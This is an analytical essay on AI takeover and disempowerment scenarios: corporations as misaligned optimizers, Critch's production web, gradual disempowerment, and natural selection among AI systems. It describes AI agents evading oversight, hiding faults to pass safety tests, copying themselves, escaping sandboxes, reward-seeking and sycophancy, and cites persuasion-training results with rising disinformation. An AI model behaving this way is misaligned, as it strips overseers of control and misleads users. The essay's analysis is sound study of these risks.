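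Hiring more people doesn't speed up work whose steps must be done in order. A company may process a million invoices overnight but take a month to answer one letter, and that slowness gives regulators time to react. An AI system could process as many invoices and also answer the letter immediately.

Arbital adds that corporations make avoidable mistakes. Outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and its share price may fall as soon as it does something foolish. A company also can't redesign its employees' brains, and its attempts to improve its own thinking often just create more bureaucracy.

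Employees also have their own interests, so an executive may pass up a profit for fear of prosecution. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, much of the benefit would go to people other than those who risked prison. Even a tobacco company's staff might refuse to go along with a plan that would kill them. No part of a corporation stores a complete ranking of outcomes that its employees would defend whatever the consequences, and other firms, governments and the public limit what it can do. Arbital contrasts corporations with a machine that could copy itself, improve its own algorithms and overpower all its rivals.

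Nobody has built that machine, and it is uncertain how far it could outperform its rivals, but the observations about firms don't depend on it. One reason corporations haven't been more dangerous is that they have needed people, and Stross points out that they now keep each employee only until software can do the job more efficiently.

### Which similarities support which conclusions

| Property | Firm | Market system | AI system |
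|---|---|---|---|
| Represented objective | Partial: budgets, profit targets and bonuses, alongside managers' own aims | None for the whole | Usually an explicit score in training, which the trained system may not represent |
| Speed | Human speed on step-by-step work, much faster on work it can divide | Fast for prices, slow for factories | Faster than people at many tasks |
| Unity of action | Moderate | Low | High within one system, uncertain among several |
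| Dependence on human labour | High, but falling | High, but falling | Low for many tasks, though people still supply chips and power |
| Ability to rewrite itself | Can change its rules and staff, but not how people think | Changes as firms enter, leave, adapt and lobby | Developers can retrain it, and it can help write software |
| Correction by law | Fines, prosecution of managers, dissolution | Taxes, antitrust law, property rules | Mostly through developers and users |

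Firms and AI systems both respond to targets that leave out things people care about. Kolt's earlier article *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who compares investors with AI programmers because neither can write a rule for every situation. This similarity gives reason to expect that both will do well on whatever is measured and neglect the rest. Pursuing a target to the point of human extinction would also require unity and single-mindedness that firms lack.

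Regulation's good record is a poor guide to AI because of the differences in speed and labour. Governments made cars safer with rules on seat belts and crumple zones, but this took decades. Stross thinks such methods work even less well on AIs that change faster than the law can. He says a European rule on website cookies arrived in 2011, when companies were already tracking people in other ways. However, firms that change slowly can also escape control if they capture their regulators.

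A tax can redirect a market even though the market has no overall objective, as the fine did in Alexander's lake example. A tax would redirect an AI system only if the system, or someone able to change it, cared about the money.

Courts can take a company's assets or dissolve it. AI agents are not legal persons, and Kolt warns that it may be hard to hold a founder liable for what autonomous agents do. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving agents a corporate form, the "A-corp", so that courts could confiscate a misaligned agent's assets and dissolve the A-corp. This threat might restrain an agent that needed the A-corp's money, but it would be weaker against one that could keep running elsewhere.

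### Political uses

Chiang and Stross used the analogy to shift attention from future machines to existing companies. According to Boing Boing (2017), both thought that technology billionaires project onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally command. Replying in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander accepted that corporations and future AI were both "non-human optimizers" but denied that this made AI harmless. He pointed out that fusion power plants resemble stars, yet nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible.

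Some of his commenters objected that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and had not tried to prove AI safe. They were right about Chiang's main subject, but he also wrote that technologists' fears needn't reflect a real threat. He explained those fears by the technologists' own attitudes, and that explanation isn't evidence about what AI will do.

Recent versions of the comparison are more specific about the companies. In a lecture quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), the writer Cory Doctorow says AI companies promise investors that a boss will replace an employee with AI, keep half the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that could give each doctor more time with patients, or could let a practice give one doctor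 five times as many patients and fire the other four. The piece opposes slowing AI development and favours taxes, stronger antitrust enforcement and broader duties for corporations. Yet it classes chatbots' flattery as a technological problem while saying that developers choose to train models that please users. Incentives can evidently cause technical faults, so working on either problem doesn't make the other less urgent.

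Other people welcome the resemblance. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a profile of Land, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's wish for a "techno-capital upward spiral" that continues forever. A milder argument is that corporations are misaligned superintelligences that have made people richer, so AI probably will too. But corporations made people richer while depending on them as workers and customers, and an AI system might not need people in either role.

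The analogy can also support the view that alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people want, is hard. If governments still can't make corporations serve the public, they may do worse with AI, which is faster and stranger. But officials often know which rule would prevent a corporate harm and don't impose it, because companies lobby against it or no authority covers everyone involved. Those failures are a reason to doubt that governments will make developers use a safe method if one exists, but they are weak evidence about whether engineers can find one.

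## Automated economies and loss of human control

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay he described as "inspired by" Nick Land, Alexander imagined companies that no longer needed people as workers or customers. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It exists to make money, but the people in it also have other aims. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm that searches for better designs, its staff with robots, and its chief executive with software that runs businesses. Each replacement raises profits and removes someone who wanted something besides profit. Alexander calls the result an ascended economy, in which economic activity drifts away from human control until it has no connection to it.

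### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar future in more detail in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the first version of his story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing firms turn it into management software. The software recommends decisions based on a company's accounts and messages, and managers soon let it direct their staff. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes even chief executives.

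The most automated companies negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with each other. Suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and factories whose robots can make almost anything form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One company in the web writes software that does engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced most of the web's human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

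Human oversight then lapses for fairly ordinary reasons. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors little to examine. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so courts looking for harm to consumers find none. Board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, people depend on the facilities for basic needs and can't get past the facilities' defences. The companies gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and people die out.

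In Critch's second version of the story, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports on spending, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency have deals with almost every major company within 150 days. The order of events, their speed and the actors responsible vary, but in every version competitive pressure to produce increases automation and reduces human control.

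Several stories by one author with the same ending are not evidence that the ending is likely. The third version requires countries to compete harder than they have over corporate tax, where governments only partly matched each other's cuts. The last step, in which a company that nobody supervises uses up the oxygen, is the least explained, because such a company might do many other things instead.

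### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch tells the story several times to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course whichever actors carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead. Critch adds that to keep one person from going to the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that person's.

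He suspects that any such process has a control loop that keeps it on course. In the production web, the loop is competition, which rewards faster ways of producing and eliminates slower ones, including people. He writes that this pressure doesn't "care" (his quotation marks) whether managers or engineers are eliminated first. But he declines to call the process an agent, because he thinks the label would confuse more than it helps. He gives a rough definition for readers who want to use the label anyway, but advises against applying it here.

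That restraint does not weaken his argument. Alexander's polluted lake is also a robust agent-agnostic process, since it ends up dirty whichever farmer disconnects a filter first, and the farmers' incentives are enough to explain why. But the restaurant is a more hopeful example than the lake or the market. The walkers want to stay together, so once the group changes its mind, nobody has a reason to go on alone. A company, however, gains by automating even if all its rivals have agreed to stop, so an agreement among companies would need enforcement.

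Critch wants people to work on both the actors and the process. They could give every AI system a strong preference against human extinction and reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He also points out some of these processes are good, and endorses a proposal for competition among providers of AI regulation.

### Whether production is anyone's goal

Paul Christiano challenged the story in the comments on the post. Critch had written that each company's objective could loosely be described as maximizing production, and Christiano asked why any company would have that goal if its AI served its shareholders. Such a company, he argued, would still automate, trade with other automated companies and invest as efficiently as they did, but then pay the proceeds to its owners. Competition might determine how much it invested, but not what anyone did with the returns. An AI chief executive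 that wanted to help the board would warn it of trouble and work as hard to secure oxygen for people as electricity for machines. Christiano also cited Shulman's argument that keeping one's values is almost no competitive disadvantage, even in a race across the universe.

Critch answered with an account of how a board loses control. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may prevent one. Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could still be a considerable advantage early on, while companies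 were handing over control.

Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. On his reading, the story describes a failure to build AI systems that serve their owners, and competition makes that failure worse. He also doubted that values could lose influence quickly through competition. He estimated that if people on average reinvest 99 percent of their income and one person reinvests 95 percent, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. The fall is only about 31 percent if the growth rate of a person's wealth is proportional to their reinvestment rate.

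Critch then imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group emerges in one of them that cares only about efficiency, and its automated companies give that culture an advantage. The other culture copies those companies to keep up. Critch argued that companies with such simple aims would cooperate easily and could eventually overwhelm both cultures. Christiano asked why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate with each other better than America and China do, since a firm that gave its discoveries to foreign rivals would lose out to firms that sold theirs. Critch suggested that highly automated companies would be better at making deals. That is a reason to expect more deals, but it doesn't explain why the deals would leave out the companies' owners.

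Christiano and Critch were partly discussing different sacrifices. Christiano's saver gives up some income, whereas Critch's boards would give up speed, which could be a much larger loss. Suppose automated companies double their capital every month, but board meetings slow a supervised company to doubling every two months. After a year, the unsupervised company has grown 4,096-fold and the supervised one 64-fold. If they started at the same size, the supervised company now has about 1.5 percent of their combined capital. Nobody knows whether supervision would slow a company that much, and AI systems that reliably served their owners would need less supervision.

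Kosoy agreed with Christiano that the AI systems in the stories fail their own users. She added that systems that didn't fail their users could probably solve the bargaining problem too. Owners could ask their AI systems to design better cooperators. An uncooperative AI would have reason to rewrite itself as a cooperative one if it saw even a small chance that its rivals would do the same. This incentive is plausible if an AI can make its cooperation conditional. In the lake example, a farmer would risk almost nothing by installing a switch that ran his filter only while all the other filters were running.

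A conditional promise is useful only if others can check it. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson writes that one country's AI might have to inspect a foreign AI's code and training data to verify that it will keep its word, and the foreign government might refuse for fear that the inspector would pass on secrets. Such promises may also come too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that agreements to share power may be feasible only if people start on them earlier.

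In the discussion, Shulman trusted governments to prevent extinction. He argued that a few large powers control most of the world's economy, and that they have regulated companies and invaded countries for much weaker reasons. If their AI advisers were honest, they would learn of the danger in time. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that a race between cultures would end in human extinction this century, and about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power.

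Christiano's position requires AI systems that tell their owners the truth and return resources on request, even when nobody is checking. It also requires property to stay secure and supervision to stay cheap. Critch has to assume that companies will accept systems that fall short of this standard of behavior because they are faster, and that neither boards nor governments will agree to slow down after hearing the warnings. Even if Christiano is right, companies that serve their shareholders may do little for people who own no shares.

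### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to culture and government in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a social system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, so an economy can be "misaligned" in their sense without having a goal. People steer such systems by voting and by choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' need for human work matters more. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and payments for labour are about 60 percent. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and therefore most of their influence as customers.

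In the economy, much as in Critch's story, companies that insist on strict human oversight lose to those that don't. In culture, the competitors are ideas and practices. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but that limit would disappear if AI systems could keep it going. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. News stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

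Competition between states pushes governments to use AI in defence and economic planning. Governments have had practical reasons to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content, since they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less, and taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect. Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on governments to restrain the economy could therefore just move the problem to the state. A state that taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income makes up for lost wages, but its citizens then rely for money on a government that no longer needs them.

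Competition among companies, among ideas and among great powers are different kinds of competition, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. Companies can go bankrupt, so both selection and incentives shape their behavior. Ideas can spread without anybody weighing the consequences. Great powers are few, seldom disappear and sometimes sign treaties, so they may be able to resist competitive pressure that companies can't.

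Davidson objects that the economic part of the argument overlooks capital. When wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and by default the owners are people. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent. Very few people would be owners, but they would have money that AI systems could invest for them. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power if their AI systems told them the truth. They could see the danger coming, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. Davidson concludes that the story is convincing only if AI is misaligned or a small elite ends up with all the power, and guesses that each of these is about ten times more likely than everyone losing control even though engineers have solved alignment.

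Kulveit replied that formal ownership can survive the loss of real control. Britain's tax office collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter pointed out that people noticed when English kings lost their power, since Charles I fought Parliament over it and was executed. One of Kulveit's co-authors said that someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but couldn't do so once labour had no value.

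Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that all people would lose power and much weaker against the claim that most would. It also depends on AI systems being truthful, and Davidson considers a scenario in which they aren't. Some twenty AI companies compete by selling systems that flatter their customers and play down the risks. Anyone who wants to keep up must use systems that divert more than 99 percent of the value to their own ends and pass on the rest, and people adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than expected, though still unlikely on such a scale.

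*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Someone who sees this happening might interrupt it, and a gradual process would leave more time to do so than a sudden takeover would.

### What people still supply

Several of these arguments depend on whether AI systems will keep needing people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between people and an AI that doesn't care about them. In the model, θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human cooperation. If θ is 0.8, the AI can produce 100 units with people's help or 80 alone, so it will give up at most a fifth of the resources for that help.

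Competition among AIs raises the share that people receive for their cooperation. If several AIs bid for a human population that can work with only one of them, each will raise its offer until winning is worth no more than losing. People then get a share of 1 − θ, provided that it is enough to sustain their work. This share is the full value of their cooperation, so more bidders can't raise it further.

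Whether that share is enough depends on what people can do with it. In Mohseni's calculations, a share *x* gives people a payoff of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productively people can use resources. Before AI, people have all the resources and *s* is 1. If AI raises *s* to 5, they need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before. The table shows the most people could then get from competition among AIs.

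| Output the AI keeps without people (θ) | People's share of resources | Their payoff compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 145% |
| 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Competition among people weakens their bargaining position with an AI. If the AI can buy the same help from any of several groups, they undercut each other until each ends up no better off than it would have been without a deal. A group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips, can do well while everyone else falls behind.

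Economists sometimes answer worries about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trade even with a partner who is better at everything. Mohseni accepts that this keeps θ below 1, but the value of people's contribution must also exceed the cost of living as comfortably as it did before. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but most of the American horse and mule population disappeared.

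The outcomes in the bottom rows of the table are not inevitable. People who could turn down a poor offer and keep their land and energy would be no worse off than before AI. Mohseni's pessimistic conclusion depends on an AI taking those resources or outbidding people for them. The model also does not refute Christiano's main argument, because he assumed AI systems that care about their owners' interests. It does refute the hope that an indifferent AI would look after people merely because growth had made them easy to support, since an AI that neither needs nor fears people loses something, however small, by leaving them anything.

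How much AI still needs people is partly an empirical question. People might keep a role because they have better taste, or because customers like to buy from other people. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested both possibilities in a market for simple computer games with 1,025 American participants. Human designers gave instructions to an AI coding agent in three rounds and tried out the game between rounds. For the competing games, a language model sent the same agent a single message and never tested the result. Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of amateur designers. Professionals from creative industries did better than the amateurs but worse than the AI.

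Telling buyers who had designed a game barely changed the advantage of the AI's games, which was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them. Before they watched the AI at work, amateur designers had expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had expected 17 cents more.

Local demand can keep a wasteful concrete plant open. A preference for human designers could similarly have protected a firm that employed them, but the buyers in this experiment showed no such preference. However, they didn't know the designers and played each game for only about a minute, and people may feel differently about a teacher or a musician they know. The result fits the early part of Critch's story, in which companies that keep people in the work fall behind. It offers little evidence about the later part, because people did all the buying in this market, while the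 companies in the production web sell mainly to each other.

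## Selection among AI systems

The buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment chose between games made by people and games made by an AI. Customers also choose among AI systems, and developers base new systems on those that did well. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that this amounts to natural selection and will probably make the most influential future systems selfish. He means selfish behaviour, with or without selfish intent. For example, a male lion behaves selfishly in this sense when he kills a rival's cubs, because he leaves more cubs of his own without knowing why he does it.

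### Why selfish systems might spread

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three. Systems will differ because users such as banks and armies want different things from them. Developers reuse designs and data, so even a system trained from scratch resembles its predecessors. Customers adopt some systems more than others, and rival developers imitate the popular ones. Web browsers already evolve in this way. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

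Lewontin's conditions, like the Price equation, leave open which traits will spread. Browsers meet these conditions, for example, and pop-up blockers were among the features that spread. Hendrycks therefore needs a second premise, that selection among AI agents favours selfishness. In his clearest argument for it, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when that is advantageous. It may rarely do so, but Hendrycks expects it to perform better overall and therefore to spread.

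The option to break the law gives an AI agent an advantage only if violations are rarely caught or the penalties are small. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns a company $1,000 and costs it $100,000 if an inspector finds out. If inspectors catch one shortcut in fifty, each costs $2,000 on average, which is more than it earns, so the company does better with a law-abiding agent. If they catch only one in two hundred, the average cost falls to $500 and the company profits more from an agent that will take the shortcut.

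Hendrycks expects selfish behaviour in AI agents to become harder to detect, because an agent can succeed by only appearing useful. He thinks selfish agents would persuade their overseers to give them more freedom, make themselves indispensable to power grids and financial systems, and eventually design their own successors. Millions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. Natural selection sometimes produces altruism, mainly toward relatives and those who can return a favour, but he doubts that this would protect people once AI systems surpass them.

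Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He often counts it as selfish when an AI system automates a task and leaves someone jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, gives the example of AI managers that lay off thousands of workers. By this standard, an obedient program that replaces a payroll department is selfish, and such programs may well spread. But their success would be poor evidence that the programs Hendrycks fears most, those that resist being switched off, will also spread.

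### Breeding and domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and usually kill or refuse to breed from dogs that attack people. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 because people decided what to train, release and withdraw, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild.

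Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that selection applies to AI, then predicts the traits that evolve when nobody chooses which variants reproduce. In an appendix, Hendrycks says he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the same theory covers both, but a biologist still expects lions, which evolved by natural selection, to behave differently from spaniels, which people bred.

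A domesticated system can still be dangerous, as they acknowledge. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army may want lethal machines. An obedient system can also harm people who had no say in choosing it. In Alexander's lake example, a program that served Steve perfectly would disconnect his filter. Domestication is therefore a good answer to the fear that AI systems will come to pursue their own survival, but not much of one to the fear that competitors will use obedient systems to harm everybody else.

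Boudry and Friederich answer worries about the market by pointing to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers have an unusually good reason to pay for safety, because they will be on the plane. Regulators also know how aircraft and reactors tend to fail, whereas AI systems can cause harm in many unrelated ways, and developers don't fully understand how these systems work. Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers to farmers before modern genetics, who sometimes bred poisonous potatoes by accident.

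A system that is already somewhat selfish might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to be responsible, hidden selfishness would have to increase over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, though it leaves open whether selfishness could arise in some other way. Boudry and Friederich do agree with him that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power.

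Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, takes the reply further. Living things have to feed and repair themselves, and evolution gave them drives to do so. A language model has no such drive, because the staff of a data centre keep it running. If the power failed, Heylighen writes, the model would simply stop. Users select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects the systems to become submissive, or even sycophantic, rather than selfish. He worries that chatbots confirm people's delusions, and cites cases of psychosis and suicide. His argument makes domestication less reassuring, since users can select for a trait that harms them.

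Heylighen goes too far in claiming that nothing in the way people select and train AI could produce a desire for power. An agent with a long task may need money, access and time to finish it, and could seek them for that reason even without a survival instinct. Boudry and Friederich set that argument aside as separate from natural selection. Heylighen rejects it on the grounds that no real intelligence could compute the consequences of its actions well enough to maximize a fixed goal, but an agent doesn't have to maximize anything to recognize that being switched off would keep it from finishing its task.

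### What would separate the two views

The biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They trust breeders less than Boudry does. Selecting cows for milk doesn't make them harder to control, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. They think this will make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They add that imperfect controls on reproduction would favour whatever evades them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

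Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent can change files and run other programs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that anybody can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, which they think resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a central plan. He argues that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one dangerous type. His argument holds only if their tastes do differ, but most platforms share the aim of keeping users longer.

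In July 2026 the journal PNAS published a short commentary by Boudry and a response, *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argue that people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and exploited security flaws to do so without permission. They grant that evolution did not produce this ability, but warn that the ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to start.

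Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also judged by behaviour, before anyone understood genes. He also denies that deception benefits a language model in use, because the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This overlooks how developers choose what to release. If they keep the version that passes a safety test, and it passed by hiding a fault, the deception helped it spread. A commenter on his post described an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such an escape is a failure of control, but it becomes natural selection only if the escaped systems make copies that differ and some copies spread faster than others.

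Both sides agree that blind selection would be dangerous, so much of their disagreement is about measurable facts. These include how many AI systems are running that no person decided to copy, and whether those systems pass on differences that affect their spread. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, can be hard to classify. Müller and colleagues think it comes closer to an ecosystem, while Boudry notes that people still set the coding tests that determine which versions survive. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, since regulators can't act on the distinction until they can measure it.

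For systems that people do choose, a test would have to follow a harmful trait through several generations of products. Reporting unfinished work as finished would be a suitable trait, because users dislike it but often fail to notice it. Hendrycks's prediction would look better if agents with this habit gained customers faster than developers could train it away, while domestication would be the better description if retraining removed it faster. Boudry cites evidence that newer models score higher on alignment tests, but a model that hid its faults well would score higher too, so audits of agents' ordinary work would be more informative.

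### How traits spread during training

Selection also takes place within a single system during training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out responses, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Heylighen considers this a faster version of evolution's trial and error. A behavior that raises the score can become more common even if no developer wanted it.

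In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, propose a mathematical framework for this process. They predict that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified example makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to be reinforced, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards has 10,000. With a hundred kinds of task, the trick has 100 chances and the habit still has 10,000. Developers who vary the training to make a system more widely useful might therefore also strengthen its tendency to please the grader. Such a system would be submissive, as Heylighen expects, but it would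 submit to whatever scores it, not necessarily to its user.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tests what happens when the score rewards persuasion and ignores honesty. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or article. Another language model, playing 20 audience members with different personalities, then chose between the two messages. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

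El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on material not used in training. They used a third language model, GPT-4o, to look for harmful content, and had people check its accuracy. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Harm | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
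|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

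El and Zou found that harmful output rose in nine of ten cases, each case being one kind of harm in one model. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell under both training methods. Many of the increases started from low rates. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation by 57 percent, or about five more misleading pitches per thousand. Disinformation in posts rose by an average of 71 percent across the four trained versions, but this was only half a percentage point. Qwen's low starting rate inflates the relative figure.

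The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it was. Its social media figures all come from one trained model, but its sales and election figures each combine results from two. The 6.3 percent increase in sales is from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent, while the 14.0 percent increase in deceptive marketing is from Llama with text feedback. In the election results, the 4.9 percent gain in vote share is from Llama with text feedback, while the increases of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populism are from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 percent in vote share. With text feedback, Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2 percent, slightly more than the abstract's figure, and its populism rose by 8.5 percent, which is less.

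These gains are also percentage points above an even split, not increases in sales or votes in the usual sense. A gain of 6.3 means the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message in 56.3 percent of comparisons. A commenter on Liberman's post about the paper mocked the "spurious precision" of figures such as 188.6 percent. The mismatched pairs are a more serious fault, since the title describes a bargain in which a model gains an advantage by behaving worse.

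El and Zou's tables only loosely support a link between competitive gains and harm. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won 50.08 percent of comparisons, practically no gain, yet their misrepresentation rose by a larger percentage than any other trained version's. Llama's posts became more popular and less false. El and Zou find a strong positive correlation between gains and harm in eight of ten cases, but each case compares only an untrained model and two trained versions, so a strong correlation is easy to get. There is firmer evidence that training on the audience's preferences usually made the messages somewhat more harmful, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The models' persuasiveness also carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

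Despite its name, *Moloch's Bargain* involves very little competition. The two messages in each training comparison came from the same model, and El and Zou chose both the objective and the algorithm that pursued it. No seller lost customers to a rival or faced a dilemma, and a monopolist could train a model the same way to increase its sales. The experiment shows the effect of optimizing a proxy, the audience's preference, that does not measure truthfulness. The audience saw only the messages and had no product description to check them against.

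In a test of leaderless competition, several developers would decide separately whether to train their models this way, and customers could leave after discovering that a pitch had misled them. Honest sellers might still lose, or they might do well because customers returned to them.

### AI agents that share a resource

Experiments in which several AI agents share one resource more closely resemble the lake of fish farms, because no single algorithm chooses the joint outcome. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five language-model agents a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents could talk to each other and decided how much to catch, and then the remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons. The agents could catch ten tons each every month indefinitely, but catching twenty each would empty the lake in a month. The stock collapsed with most models, and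 even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54 percent of runs across this and two similar problems.

Talking helped, as it did in Ostrom's laboratory, and so did prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to agents that didn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. Steve's problem was different, because he understood the lake and still gained by disconnecting his filter. The much more capable models released since 2024 may avoid the agents' mistakes.

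Better reasoning does not always produce more cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which each could contribute to a public good or free ride. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often failed to cooperate, while some conventional models cooperated consistently.

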